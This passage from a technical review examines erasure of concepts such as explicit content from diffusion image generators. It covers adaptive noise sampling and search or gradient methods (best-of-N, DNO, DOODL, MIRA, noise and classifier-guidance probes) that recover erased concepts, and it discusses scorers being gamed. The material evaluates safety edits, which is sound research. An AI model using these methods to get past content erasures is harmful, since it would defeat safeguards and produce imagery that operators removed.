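| RECELER | 6.3% | 17.3% | 33.0% |
| ACE | 5.7% | 12.3% | 24.6% |
| ESD | 5.3% | 12.75% | 24.0% |

According to the paper, the human judgments closely match the automatic results. This holds for the order of the methods, which is almost the same in all three columns, but not for the failure rates. For ESD and ACE, people found about twice as many failures as Open-NSFW2 and more than four times as many as NudeNet. Part of the gap could come from the smaller set of prompts, but it is too wide to ignore when someone quotes a failure rate as a measure of safety.

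The students' labels went into overall counts only. People would have failed more images from the new seeds, but also more prompts on the fixed seed, so it isn't clear what the re-emergence rates would be by human judgment.

### Why training on random noise may fall short

Komaei Koma and colleagues call this pattern "probabilistic forgetting" and attribute it to the small number of randomly drawn noises that erasure methods train on. The problem should get worse as erasure proceeds, because the training images come from the model being edited. When 7% of noises still lead to the concept, about 70 of every 1,000 single-image updates use an image that contains it. Once that share falls to 1%, only about 10 do, and the rest use images with little left to erase.

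To support this explanation, the paper plots a classifier's confidence for 4,000 noises before and after erasure. The plots show high peaks in the original model and smaller ones that remain after standard erasure. They are weak evidence about the real layout of the noise space because they compress arrays with thousands of entries into two dimensions and fill the gaps by interpolation, which can produce smooth, separate peaks by itself. Checking whether different training noise improves the erasure is a better test of the explanation.

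### Adaptive noise sampling

The remedy, adaptive noise sampling, gives more weight to noises from which the current model still draws the concept. A frozen classifier supplies a concept score between 0 and 1, $A_\theta(x_T,c)$, for the image that grows out of noise $x_T$. The ideal training noise would then come from a "tilted" version of the Gaussian distribution,

$$U_\theta(x_T\mid c)=\frac{\mathcal N(x_T;0,I)\,A_\theta(x_T,c)}{Z_\theta(c)},$$

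where $Z_\theta(c)$ is the average score over all Gaussian noises and makes the probabilities add up to one. A noise that leads to an obvious parachute keeps nearly all its density, and one that leads to an empty sky loses nearly all of it.

Nobody can sample from this distribution directly, because the score of a noise is unknown until the model has generated the image, and the scores change with every update. Importance sampling avoids the problem. The average loss over the tilted distribution equals a weighted average over ordinary Gaussian draws:

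$$\mathbb E_{x_T\sim U_\theta}[L]=\mathbb E_{x_T\sim\mathcal N(0,I)}\!\left[\frac{A_\theta(x_T,c)}{Z_\theta(c)}\,L\right].$$

For each update, the training program draws 20 random noises, generates a complete image from each, and scores the images. The mean of the 20 scores approximates $Z_\theta(c)$. Each image's weight is its score divided by this mean, with a small constant added to the mean to prevent division by zero. The program keeps the four images with the largest weights, adds fresh noise to them as in ordinary diffusion training, and applies the original method's erasure loss, multiplied by the weights. It treats the weights as fixed numbers, so it doesn't need to calculate gradients through the sampler or the classifier.

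For example, suppose that 2 of the 20 images show a parachute and score 0.9 each, while the other 18 score 0.02 each. The mean score is 0.108. Each parachute image gets a weight of about 8.3 and each of the others about 0.19, so the two parachute images make up 83% of the total weight instead of 10%.

The method can only work on noises that it draws. By the formula for repeated draws, if 1% of noises still lead to the concept, only about 18% of batches contain such a noise. In the other batches, the weights only magnify small differences between low scores. The runs that combined the method with ACE drew 10,000 noises over 500 training updates. They would almost certainly have missed a region that one draw in 3.5 million reaches, like the one in the previous section's toy model.

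### What the remedy achieves

Adaptive noise sampling can only be added to methods that train in many steps, which excludes UCE, MACE and SAFREE. Komaei Koma and colleagues tried it with four methods, using NudeNet to guide the training and Open-NSFW2 for the evaluation. In this table each cell gives the result before and after:

| Method | Re-emergence rate | Failures, 20 seeds | Failures judged by people | FID |
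|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 7% → 2% | 12.75% → 5.0% | 24.0% → 2.8% | 18.49 → 18.32 |
| ACE | 4% → 0.5% | 12.3% → 1.5% | 24.6% → 1.2% | 18.45 → 18.97 |
| EAP | 25% → 10% | 28.6% → 16.0% | 37.0% → 18.6% | 16.70 → 17.75 |
| RECELER | 12% → 6% | 17.3% → 8.2% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 18.66 → 17.27 |

The re-emergence rate fell by an average of 67.2% across the four methods. Human raters also found large reductions, although for RECELER they found a reduction of only a third, compared with more than half for the detector.

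Image quality, measured by FID, improved for ESD and RECELER and worsened for ACE and EAP. The images were also scored on how well they matched their prompts with the explicit terms removed. This score improved for every method except EAP, where it fell slightly. SalUn had a re-emergence rate of 1%, but it did worst on both measures, with an FID of 22.97. ACE with adaptive sampling had a lower re-emergence rate and degraded the images much less.

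The time savings are less clear than the paper suggests. ACE needed 500 updates instead of 2,000 and EAP needed only 300, but generating 20 images for each update took 44 seconds. Total training time rose from 4 hours 40 minutes to 7 hours 20 minutes for ACE, and from 3 hours 22 minutes to 4 hours 15 minutes for EAP.

The ablations raise some doubt about why the method works, because a wide search for rare noises accounts for only a small part of the gain. When the program drew just four noises and kept all four, so that only the weighting differed between them, ACE's failures fell from 491 to 95 in 4,000 images. The full version, with 20 candidates, reduced them to 60. ESD's failures fell from 510 to 238 with four candidates and to 201 with 20.

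Another ablation made the classifier less reliable by adding noise to the images it scored. At the heaviest noise level, NudeNet's average confidence dropped from 0.77 to 0.25, yet ESD still ended with 308 failures. Worse guidance did bring more failures at each level, which suggests that targeting matters. But no ablation run used equally large batches with equal weights, so the results can't separate the effect of targeting from that of larger batches.

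For objects, the remedy slightly weakened the erasure in three of the four methods. The average recognition rate for erased objects rose from 0.1% to 0.7% with RECELER, from 1.0% to 1.3% with ACE and from 0.0% to 1.1% with EAP, but fell from 1.2% to 1.0% with ESD. EAP went from producing no recognizable parachutes to producing them in 1.6% of images, so a user who tries 20 seeds has a 28% chance of seeing one. In return, the models drew other objects better, with the largest gain in RECELER, from 72.5% to 79.9%. The paper describes the exchange as worthwhile, but weaker erasure runs against the purpose of a method meant to find the last noises that still produce a concept.

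Styles showed no such trade-off. After ESD erased Van Gogh's style, a classifier failed to recognize it in 98.43% of images, and adaptive sampling raised this to 99.00%. Adaptive sampling also raised the rate for EAP from 95.93% to 100%, while ACE and RECELER reached 100% without it.

Adaptive sampling also reduced failures in three other image generators, again tested with explicit content and 20 seeds per prompt. In Stable Diffusion 2.1, failures fell from 16.8% to 6.3% with ESD and from 35.3% to 24.6% with EAP. Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 [dev] use a transformer in place of the U-Net and need different erasure methods. In Stable Diffusion 3, failures fell from 31.1% to 23.5% with DUO. In FLUX.1, EraseAnything had already reduced failures from 38.9% to 25.1%, and adaptive sampling reduced them further to 17.6%. The benefit is smaller in these two newer designs, where roughly one image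 in five still fails.

### No test against optimized noise

The appendices include two attacks that change the prompt. Ring-A-Bell builds its prompts from a representation of the concept, without access to the erased model. UnlearnDiffAtk uses the model's weights to optimize the wording. Adaptive sampling lowered the success rate of both attacks against all four methods. The largest drop was for UnlearnDiffAtk against ESD, from 76.35% to 23.28%. Some of the other figures are weak evidence of robustness. For example, Ring-A-Bell succeeded against standard ACE in only 0.20% of images, far below the 12.3% for ordinary prompts.

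Komaei Koma and colleagues didn't test their models against optimized noise, whether selected by score or found with gradients. They claim a consistent reduction in failures, not a worst-case guarantee, and acknowledge that their sampling may have missed very rare noises. The toy model from the previous section suggests that the reduction might not slow a gradient search much. Cutting $p$ from 7% to 2%, as the remedy did for ESD's passing prompts, moves the threshold from about 1.5 to about 2.1. The search would have to go only 0.6 units farther, in a space where two random noises are typically 181 units apart.

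## Search over noise guided by a score, without gradients

Sampling random seeds measures how often a model still draws a parachute after the concept has been erased. To find just one parachute, however rare, a tester can score each image with a program and use the scores to guide the search. *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps* (Ma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied such searches as a way to get better images from models with nothing erased. Two of its search methods work directly on the initial noise. Neither needs gradients, so any program that turns an image into a number can supply the concept score.

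Best-of-N selection, which Ma and colleagues call random search, makes a single pass:

1. Draw N independent Gaussian noises.
2. Generate an image from each, using the same prompt.
3. Score the images and keep the noise that led to the best one.

Zero-order search improves one noise in many small moves:

1. Draw a single noise, called the pivot.
2. Create several neighbours at a fixed distance from it.
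3. Generate and score an image from each neighbour.
4. Make the best neighbour the new pivot and return to step 2.

Generating images takes almost all the compute. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli, 2025) gives the compute as N times the number of denoising steps for best-of-N, and multiplies that by the number of rounds for zero-order search. At 100 network evaluations per image, 20 rounds of four images take 8,000 evaluations, the same as best-of-80. Both searches need less compute if they use rough previews. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, Ma and colleagues used 50 evaluations for each candidate and 250 for the final image.

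### What each search needs from the system

Best-of-N works if the tester has black-box access and can choose the seeds. The score saves the tester from looking through all N images, but it doesn't make a parachute any more likely to appear among them.

Zero-order search requires a system that accepts a noise array, so that the tester can make small changes to the noise. A tester who can only choose seeds cannot make these local moves, because even adjacent seeds such as 41 and 42 produce unrelated noises. The sampler should also be deterministic, or at least repeat the same later noise in every run. Otherwise, differences in the later noise might change the scores of two neighbours.

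### Small steps in 16,384 dimensions

A random step in 16,384 dimensions is nearly perpendicular to the direction in which the score rises fastest. Typically only $1/\sqrt{16{,}384}=1/128$ of the step's length lies along that direction, and half of all random steps lower the score. Trying several neighbours helps only a little, because the best of four moves about 1.03/128 of its length in that direction on average.

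The earlier toy model, in which a parachute appears once $u\cdot x_T$ passes a threshold, shows the drawback of searching without gradients. The table gives the average value of $u\cdot x_T$ that each search reaches. Local search starts at $u\cdot x_T = 0$, stays on the Gaussian shell and always moves to the best of four neighbours.

| Images generated | Best-of-N | Local steps of length 1 | Local steps of length 10 |
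|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 0.2 | 1.9 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 19 | 26 |

To pass a threshold of 5, local search needs about 2,500 images with steps of length 1 and about 280 with steps of length 10. Gradient ascent needs five steps of length 1. The earlier estimate of fewer than 100 trials for a search without gradients assumed steps of 30 units or more. Large steps are harmless in the toy model, where only $u\cdot x_T$ matters, but in a real model they can replace the whole image and lose the progress of earlier rounds.

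On small budgets, fresh draws (best-of-N) do better than local moves (zero-order search), both in the table and in the published results. Ma and colleagues gave each search 2,880 network evaluations per prompt on FLUX.1 [dev], enough for 96 images, and used CLIP similarity as the score. The average score rose from 0.71 without search to 0.82 with best-of-N and 0.81 with zero-order search. Horstmann and colleagues had a budget of only 12 images. The FID of their infrared pictures improved from 74.58 to 66.74 with best-of-N and to 69.15 with zero-order search.

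Gradients may also help less in practice than in the toy model. Ma and colleagues compared zero-order search with gradient ascent on ImageNet, counting each gradient step as three times the compute of an ordinary generation. Gradient ascent improved faster at first but showed no significant advantage as the compute budget grew. However, their model could already generate the requested classes, so the search was choosing among different versions of the right object. A search for an erased parachute will usually start from images without one, so the result may not apply to it.

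### When a search overfits its score

Every scoring program makes mistakes, and a longer search has more chances to find them. Ma and colleagues call the scorer a "verifier" and this problem "verifier hacking". When they selected FLUX.1 images by a predicted aesthetic rating, that rating rose from 5.79 to 6.38, but CLIP similarity fell from 0.71 to 0.69. Selecting by CLIP similarity lowered the aesthetic rating to 5.68. These losses are small, but the harm was clearer in a test of whether objects had the colours, shapes and textures that the prompt asked for. Selecting by aesthetic rating lowered the texture result from 0.63 to 0.58.

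On ImageNet, where the score came from an image classifier, longer searches made images easier to recognize but less varied, and beyond a certain point FID got worse. Ma and colleagues attribute this partly to best-of-N, which searches the whole noise space and so quickly overfits to the score. Zero-order search stays close to its starting noise and overfits more slowly, although larger steps make it overfit faster.

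A scorer can also fail on images unlike those it was trained on. Horstmann and colleagues show two synthetic infrared images where an unmodified CLIP model scored the less realistic one higher. After they trained CLIP on infrared images, it ranked the two correctly.

In a test of an erased model, overfitting produces false successes. Suppose a detector mistakes one image in 200 for a parachute, and the tester uses it both to select images and to count successes. Even if the model could no longer draw a parachute, the detector would report one in 11% of best-of-24 searches and 39% of best-of-100 searches. The tester can have a second detector or a person check the winner, and can also combine several scores. When Ma and colleagues ranked images by the average of three scorers, a separate language model rated the winners at 88.2 out of 100, compared with 84.3 without search and 86.2 when they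 used CLIP alone.

### Extra noise along the whole path

Lu and colleagues did use a score to select among noisy runs of erased models. Their noise-based probe keeps the original prompt and adds Gaussian noise after every denoising step:

$$\tilde x_{t-1}=D(\tilde x_t)+\eta\,\epsilon,$$

where $D$ is the ordinary denoising step, $\epsilon$ is fresh noise and $\eta$ sets its strength. In practice, they enlarge the random term that DDIM normally sets to zero, and go beyond the amount that standard random samplers add. The idea is that an erasure method may only steer generation away from the concept, in which case repeated random nudges could bring it back.

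The probe generates 24 images per prompt at different noise settings, and CLIP selects the one most similar to the concept's name. A separate classifier then judges the selected image, which partly protects against CLIP's mistakes. The probe uses no gradients, unlike Lu and colleagues' separate test with classifier guidance.

The first two columns below give the published classifier accuracies. The methods include plain gradient ascent and Task Vector. Task Vector first trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more readily, then shifts the original weights in the opposite direction. The last two columns, calculated from the ordinary rates, show the most that selection could achieve without extra noise.

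| Method | Ordinary prompt | Noise-based probe | Upper limit, best of 5 | Upper limit, best of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 30.7% | 16.7% | 58.5% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 27.7% | 4.9% | 21.4% |
| UCE | 4.4% | 21.9% | 20.1% | 66.0% |
| RECE | 4.0% | 13.0% | 18.5% | 62.5% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 11.0% | 10.5% | 41.4% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 13.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 1.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

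The probe produced large increases for ESD-x and ESD-u, outperforming the white-box prompt attack UnlearnDiffAtk, which reached 21.0% and 16.6%. A learned word vector was even more effective, reaching 65.9% for ESD-x and 71.2% for UCE. STEREO almost completely resisted the added noise. Lu and colleagues conclude that UCE and both versions of ESD mostly steer generation away from the concept, while gradient ascent and STEREO suppress it more thoroughly but do more damage to unrelated concepts.

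Each of the probe's percentages counts only the image selected from several, so it is not the chance that a single noisy run brings the concept back. The upper limits come from the formula $1-(1-p)^N$ and assume that every prompt is equally likely to succeed and that CLIP never misses a successful image. Selection among 24 ordinary images could in principle explain the whole increase for every method except ESD-u and STEREO. ESD-u is only narrowly an exception, because an ordinary rate of 1.4% instead of 1.0% would explain its result, and the published standard deviation is 0.7 percentage points.

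The number of images behind these results isn't entirely clear. *Where Do Erased Concepts Go in Diffusion Models?*, an earlier account of the probe by Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, describes taking the best of five runs. The two papers' average CLIP scores match, to within rounding, for all five methods they share. If the classifier results also come from five runs, picking the best run can't account for the increases in either version of ESD, but it could account for nearly all of UCE's.

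A fair control would generate the same number of ordinary images and use CLIP to select among them. Lu and colleagues report something close to this for three methods. With a standard random sampler and no extra noise, the classifier recognized the concept in 20.6% of images for ESD-x, 18.3% for UCE and 13.8% for ESD-u. With extra noise, the rates were higher by about 10 percentage points for ESD-x, 4 for UCE and 14 for ESD-u. They don't state whether CLIP also selected the standard sampler's images. Unless it did, some of the difference is due to selection rather than the extra noise.

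In either case, the probe changes the noise throughout sampling, so a success doesn't identify an initial noise that recovers the concept. The same $x_T$ might well produce no parachute under the ordinary sampler. The probe tests how the erased weights behave under a sampler that the defender may not have intended anyone to use.

Lu and colleagues also sketch a proof that the added noise makes the probability of generating the erased concept greater than zero. The proof assumes that deterministic sampling never reaches the concept, which would not hold for an ideal sampler, and it doesn't establish how large the probability is.

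### The missing test

Neither Ma and colleagues nor Horstmann and colleagues tested an erased model, and Lu and colleagues didn't search over the initial noise alone, so none of them directly tested whether a black-box, score-guided search over seeds revives an erased concept. *ErasureBench* (2026) reports black-box results on erased models, but for noise obtained by inversion. In *Breaking Free* (2024), Kotyan, Mao and colleagues showed that an evolutionary search over the initial noise of ordinary diffusion models can find images that classifiers mislabel.

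Komaei Koma and colleagues found that random seeds produced a parachute 1.4% of the time for UCE and 0.4% for ESD. At those rates, best-of-100 with a reliable scorer should find a parachute roughly 76% of the time for UCE and 33% for ESD. Each search would take 10,000 network evaluations.

Zero-order search is harder to predict, because the score may stay flat until a parachute appears. If the score is flat, sampling noises near the current one may explore less of the space than sampling the same number of fresh seeds.

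## Backpropagating a concept score through the sampler

A tester who has the weights of an erased model can use backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks, to calculate which change to the noise will raise the parachute score. *MIRA* argues that this kind of search can find rare images that best-of-N selection would probably miss, which is consistent with the toy model. However, researchers built these search methods to make ordinary models' images more attractive or more faithful to the prompt, and most of the evidence on how well they work comes from those tasks.

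### The chain rule over the denoising steps

The DDIM rule for one step has two terms, one for the current array and one for the predicted noise:

$$x_{t-1}=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\hat\epsilon(x_t,t),\qquad a_t=\sqrt{\frac{\alpha_{t-1}}{\alpha_t}},\qquad b_t=\sqrt{1-\alpha_{t-1}}-a_t\sqrt{1-\alpha_t}.$$

Let $J_t$ be the matrix of derivatives of $x_{t-1}$ with respect to $x_t$, so that $J_t=a_tI+b_t\,\partial\hat\epsilon/\partial x_t$. Let $J_D$ be the same for the decoder, which turns $x_0$ into pixels. The chain rule then gives the gradient of the score $s$ with respect to the initial noise:

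$$\nabla_{x_T}s=J_T^{\top}J_{T-1}^{\top}\cdots J_1^{\top}J_D^{\top}\,\nabla_{\text{image}}\,s.$$

Each $J_t$ has 16,384 rows and as many columns, but the program never writes it out. It works from right to left. It first finds how each pixel affects the score and passes that through the decoder to get an array $g_0$. Then it repeats

$$g_t=a_t\,g_{t-1}+b_t\left(\frac{\partial\hat\epsilon}{\partial x_t}\right)^{\!\top}g_{t-1}$$

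until it reaches $g_T$, which contains the effect of every entry of the initial noise on the score. The second term is ordinary backpropagation through the U-Net. With classifier-free guidance, it has to go through both the prompted and the unprompted prediction.

The gradient can grow or shrink as it passes back through the sampler. Since $a_t$ is greater than 1, the first term enlarges it at every step, but $b_t$ is negative, so the second term can cancel part or all of the increase. Liu and colleagues struggled with vanishing gradients, while Wallace and colleagues needed a much smaller step size than one-step methods use. Wallace and colleagues attribute this partly to gradients growing through repeated applications of the network.

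The choice of score also affects the gradient. Suppose a classifier turns a raw output $a$ into a probability $p=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The derivative of $p$ with respect to $a$ is $p(1-p)$, which is about one in a million when the classifier gives a parachute a one-in-a-million chance. The derivative of $\log p$ is $1-p$, which is close to 1. Maximizing $\log p$ therefore removes one reason for a score to stay flat until the concept appears, but it can't help if the gradient of $a$ with respect to a parachute-free picture gives no useful direction.

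### Fitting the calculation into memory

Calculating $g_t$ requires the activations, the intermediate values that the U-Net computed at step $t$. Storing them for every step takes memory proportional to the number of steps. Wallace and colleagues put the total at about a terabyte for 50 steps of a state-of-the-art model, or about 20 gigabytes per step.

Gradient checkpointing saves memory by discarding activations and recomputing them during the backward pass. According to Wallace and colleagues, holding memory constant in this way multiplies the computation of each backward pass by the number of steps. This would apply to a program that kept only the starting noise, since going back through 50 steps would require running 50 steps, then 49, then 48 and so on, for a total of 1,275.

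But the arrays between steps are tiny compared with the activations. All 50 together take up about 3 megabytes, so a program can store them and recompute the activations one step at a time. This method, called checkpointing, requires one extra forward pass through the sampler. Tang and colleagues use it with the ordinary DDIM sampler. They produced their examples on a single A800 graphics processor with Stable Diffusion XL, a larger successor to the models discussed so far.

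Wallace and colleagues took another route and rebuilt the intermediate arrays instead of storing them. Their method, DOODL (Direct Optimization of Diffusion Latents), replaces DDIM with EDICT, a sampler that runs backwards exactly. A DDIM step is hard to undo because recovering $x_t$ requires the network's prediction at $x_t$, the very array that is missing. EDICT avoids the problem by carrying two arrays, $x_t$ and $y_t$, which start out identical. It updates each one with the network's prediction for the other:

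$$x'=a_t\,x_t+b_t\,\hat\epsilon(y_t,t),\qquad y'=a_t\,y_t+b_t\,\hat\epsilon(x',t).$$

Given $x'$ and $y'$, we can compute $\hat\epsilon(x',t)$, solve the second equation for $y_t$, and then solve the first for $x_t$. After each update, EDICT also mixes the two arrays slightly to keep them from drifting apart. The mixing is linear, so it is reversible too.

With EDICT, memory use no longer depends on the number of steps, but each step requires two predictions, so a 50-step image with guidance takes 200 network evaluations instead of 100. Noise tuned for EDICT might not produce the same image in the sampler that users run, so anyone testing an erasure should regenerate the image in that sampler before counting the concept as recovered.

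Few-step generators shorten the chain. ReNO, a baseline in *MIRA*, optimizes the noise of one-step models, where the product contains only one $J_t$. But a few-step generator is a different network from the erased model, so its behaviour is not evidence about the erasure. A tester could instead run the erased model with fewer DDIM steps during the search. The same noise gives broadly similar images in short and long DDIM runs, so noise found this way has a reasonable chance of working in a longer run, but the tester would have to check.

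The shortcut that takes the least computation is to backpropagate through one step instead of the whole chain. The DDIM rule already computes an estimate of the finished picture at every step, and the program can score that estimate. The estimate is poor when $x_t$ is mostly noise, because many clean pictures are compatible with the same array and a network trained to minimize squared error predicts something like their average. Wallace and colleagues show this for the prompt "A kangaroo in a field", where a single step from high noise gives a picture very different from the result of 50 steps. A gradient that improves the blurred average may do nothing for the final image, or make it worse.

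### DOODL's update and what it achieved

DOODL starts from one Gaussian draw and repeats the following:

1. Generate a pair of images with EDICT and score random crops of both.
2. Backpropagate the average score to the initial noise.
3. Limit the size of each entry of the gradient, combine it with earlier gradients (momentum), and move the noise, adding a small random disturbance.
4. Average the two arrays and rescale the result to the length of the original draw.

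If $\tilde x$ is the averaged array after the move, the last step is

$$x_T\leftarrow\lVert x_T^{(0)}\rVert\,\frac{\tilde x}{\lVert\tilde x\rVert}.$$

The averaging keeps the two arrays from drifting apart and spoiling the image, and the rescaling keeps the noise on the Gaussian shell. The rescaling doesn't limit how far the noise can move around the shell, so over many updates DOODL can turn the starting noise in any direction.

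Wallace and colleagues tested the method on ordinary Stable Diffusion. In the task closest to recovering an erased concept, they used classifiers that distinguish bird species, dog breeds and aircraft models to help the generator draw things with rare names. They then measured the change in FID against real photographs of each class, relative to images generated without a classifier:

| Subject | Guidance with one-step estimates | DOODL |
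|---|---|---|
| Birds | 6.1% worse | 3.2% better |
| Dogs | 0.27% worse | 5.3% better |
| Aircraft | 13.7% worse | 0.4% better |

The one-step method made results worse in every case, which is good evidence that the bias of its gradients matters in practice. But DOODL's own gains are small. Its images got somewhat closer to the right class, which is a much weaker result than producing an object that the model had stopped generating.

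The other main test used difficult prompts from DrawBench, a benchmark of unusual scenes and combinations of objects, with nine seeds per prompt. One CLIP model guided the search and another, trained by a different group, scored the results. DOODL's scores were 3.1% and 2.6% higher than those of one-step guidance in the two categories tested. In the category of highly implausible scenes, the share of images that people judged to match the prompt was 11.3% higher than with ordinary Stable Diffusion. The two CLIP models shared some training data, so the human result is more convincing.

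### Direct Noise Optimization

Tang and colleagues call their version Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). With the deterministic DDIM sampler, it optimizes only the initial noise $x_T$. It can also use the random version of DDIM and optimize the noise added at every step along with $x_T$, which for 100 steps means adjusting about 1.6 million numbers instead of 16,384. *MIRA* compares DNO with its own method in this second setting. Because this search is more powerful than one over the initial noise alone, the results may overstate what an attack on $x_T$ could do.

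In a small experiment, Tang and colleagues trained a diffusion model to place points on a flat ring, then applied DNO with a reward that had many separate peaks. The points gathered increasingly around the peaks after 10, 50 and 100 gradient steps. Because they went to local peaks, an audit that failed to recover a concept from a single starting noise would be weak evidence that the model had erased it.

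The proof that each step improves the average reward requires a step size below $2/L$, where $L$ measures how quickly the gradient can change from one noise to another. If tiny changes in the noise can transform the image, $L$ is very large and the steps covered by the proof are very short. The proof doesn't show how many steps a search needs.

DNO's probability regularizer is meant to stop the search from entering regions that Gaussian sampling almost never reaches. It cuts the noise into $m$ short pieces $z_1,\dots,z_m$ and measures two deviations:

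$$M_1=\left\lVert\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_i\right\rVert,\qquad M_2=\left\lVert\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m z_iz_i^{\top}-I\right\rVert.$$

Both are close to zero for independent Gaussian entries. Results from high-dimensional statistics bound the probability of deviations as large as the ones observed, and DNO penalizes the search when that probability becomes very small. The array of all ones passes a test of length but fails this one badly. When it is cut into 8,192 pairs, the average pair is $(1,1)$, so $M_1$ is 1.41, compared with roughly 0.016 for Gaussian noise. DNO repeats the calculation after random shuffles of the entries, because the search could otherwise adapt to one way of cutting the array.

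The regularizer measures whether the noise looks Gaussian, not how far it is from its starting point or how often random noises lead to a similar image. In the earlier toy model, it would barely penalize a move towards the concept along a direction that itself looks random.

Some scores have no usable gradient. A detector might run on someone else's server, for example, and return only a number. A tester could try to estimate the whole gradient by perturbing the noise, but each trial would require another complete image. Tang and colleagues use a hybrid. The chain rule separates the effect of the image on the score from the effect of the noise on the image, and only the first is unavailable. DNO estimates that part and sends the estimate back through the sampler by ordinary backpropagation. The simplest estimate of this kind nudges the finished image $x$ in $q$ random directions $\xi_i$ and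 compares the scores:

$$\hat g=\frac1q\sum_{i=1}^q\frac{s(x+\mu\xi_i)-s(x)}{\mu}\,\xi_i,$$

where $\mu$ is the size of the nudge. Each trial then costs one call to the scorer and no new run of the sampler. But random nudges make a picture grainy, and a scorer trained on clean pictures may judge such images badly. A detector that answers only yes or no creates a worse problem, because all the differences are zero until one of the nudges changes its answer.

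In either version, the tester still needs white-box access to the diffusion model. Tang and colleagues report that DNO matched or beat existing methods, including ones that retrain the model, on several measures of image quality and preference, in what they consider a reasonable time per image. Their experiments, like DOODL's, used unedited models.

### A higher score without the content

Small changes to pixels can make an image classifier detect something that isn't in the picture. Wallace and colleagues hoped to avoid this by optimizing the noise instead. They reasoned that changes passed through an image generator are more likely to alter the picture visibly.

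Optimizing the noise can raise the reward while removing what the prompt asked for. When *MIRA* used DNO to raise a predicted aesthetic rating for the prompt "generate an image of a fly", the rating rose but the picture no longer showed a fly. When the reward was darkness, DNO produced almost completely black images and lost the white cat in the prompt. Both failures occurred despite DNO's noise regularizer.

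The rewards in these examples don't measure the subject of the picture, so the search wasn't constrained to preserve it. A parachute classifier does measure the subject, but the optimizer can exploit its mistakes, as the plain gradient attack often did in Liu and colleagues' searches. A high concept score at the end of an optimization therefore doesn't prove that the image contains the concept, and the image still has to be checked.

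*MIRA* argues that no constraint on the noise can solve the problem. Its Proposition 1 states that closeness in noise space does not imply that the resulting image distributions are close, and the paper illustrates this with examples of tiny changes to the noise. This is a sound objection to any method that relies on keeping the search near its starting point.

The proposition is less clearly an objection to DNO, whose regularizer controls typicality and allows typical noise at any distance. A different weakness of DNO is that typical noises include rare ones that lead to strange images, and a reward-guided search will move toward them. The pictures of the missing fly and the missing cat are better evidence against relying on DNO's regularizer than the proposition is.

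MIRA (short for "mitigating reward hacking") puts the constraint on the image instead. In principle, it subtracts from the reward a multiple of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, between the images that the optimized noise and the original noise produce. Nobody can compute this for full-size images, so MIRA substitutes a quantity that the network supplies during sampling. At each step, the network estimates the direction in which the noisy image would become more probable. Call this estimate $h_t$; it is the noise prediction with its sign reversed and a change of scale. MIRA adds up the squared lengths,

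$$S=\sum_t\sigma_t^2\,\lVert h_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\sigma_t$ comes from the noise schedule, and minimizes

$$-s(x_0)+\beta\,(S_0-S).$$

$S_0$ is the same sum for the original noise, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

This constraint is looser than the description suggests. $S_0$ stays fixed during the search, so the penalty only pushes $S$ upwards and never compares the new image with the old one. The KL divergence, taken literally, also doesn't fit the experiments very well. The experiments optimize every noise array in a run, so each choice of noise gives exactly one image, and the divergence between two different fixed images is infinite. The penalty may still be a useful rule of thumb, but the evidence for it has to come from the results.

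The experiments in *MIRA* covered Stable Diffusion 1.5 and XL, with rewards for aesthetics, predicted human preference, and brightness or darkness. Because reward hacking inflates the reward score, *MIRA* relies mainly on head-to-head comparisons, with GPT-4o as the judge. MIRA won more than 60% of these against strong alternatives. In a separate study with human judges, it won 80.30% against methods such as DNO. Its raw aesthetic scores were lower than DNO's, as one would expect if part of DNO's advantage came from exploiting the scorer. DNO's images also moved further from the model's usual output as the search went on, while MIRA's hardly moved.

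Each search took 50 rounds of 100 denoising steps. With guidance, the forward passes alone come to 10,000 network evaluations per image, as many as generating 100 images with 50 steps each and keeping the best.

MIRA also has a version for scores without gradients. It generates two images from two noises, uses the scorer only to decide which image is better, and adjusts the noises to favour that one. This is useful when a scorer ranks images more reliably than it rates them. If neither image shows a parachute, though, the scorer may have little basis for ranking them.

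A constraint like MIRA's probably wouldn't help in a search for an erased concept. It is meant to keep the output close to what the model would normally produce, and from the prompt "a photo of a parachute" a well-erased model normally produces something other than a parachute. A strong penalty might restrict the search to images without a parachute, such as an empty sky, while a weak one would again let the optimizer fool the classifier. The tester wants an image that is unusual for the erased model but ordinary as a photograph, and none of these methods measures that difference directly.

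### Gradient steering of erased models

Lu and colleagues did use gradients on erased models, in the NeurIPS version of their paper. They trained a small classifier to recognize the erased concept in the compressed, partly noisy arrays that appear during sampling. It also receives the step number, so it can take the noise level into account. At each denoising step, the probe moves the current array in the direction that raises the classifier's confidence:

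$$x_t\leftarrow x_t-\lambda\,\sigma_t\,\nabla_{x_t}\,\mathcal L\big(f(x_t,t)\big).$$

Here $f$ is the classifier, $\mathcal L$ is its loss for the label "concept present", $\lambda$ is the guidance strength and $\sigma_t$ is the current noise level. The text prompt still conditions the sampling, so the added gradient opposes the erasure's effect on the prompt's influence.

Classifier guidance avoids the memory problem because the gradient passes only through the small classifier, not the sampler. It also tests something different from an optimized starting noise. The probe changes the sampler, intervening about 50 times in one run with fresh information about the concept each time. An optimized $x_T$ has to contain all the added information from the start, and the erased model then runs without intervention. Success with classifier guidance therefore doesn't provide a starting noise that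 would work with the ordinary sampler.

An unofficial online summary of Lu and colleagues' paper lists the probe's classifier accuracies as 45.6% for UCE, 47.8% for ESD-x, 3.7% for gradient ascent and 5.8% for STEREO. When extra noise is also added, the accuracies are 75.6% for UCE, 73.3% for ESD-x and 20.3% for STEREO. These second-hand numbers call for some caution, although the summary's figures for the paper's other probes match the published ones.

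If they are right, the low figures are as informative as the high ones. The guiding classifier failed to recover the concept with gradient ascent and STEREO, where it should have succeeded if it were producing the concept mostly by itself. Its failure suggests that the pictures from UCE and ESD-x depend on something those two models retained.

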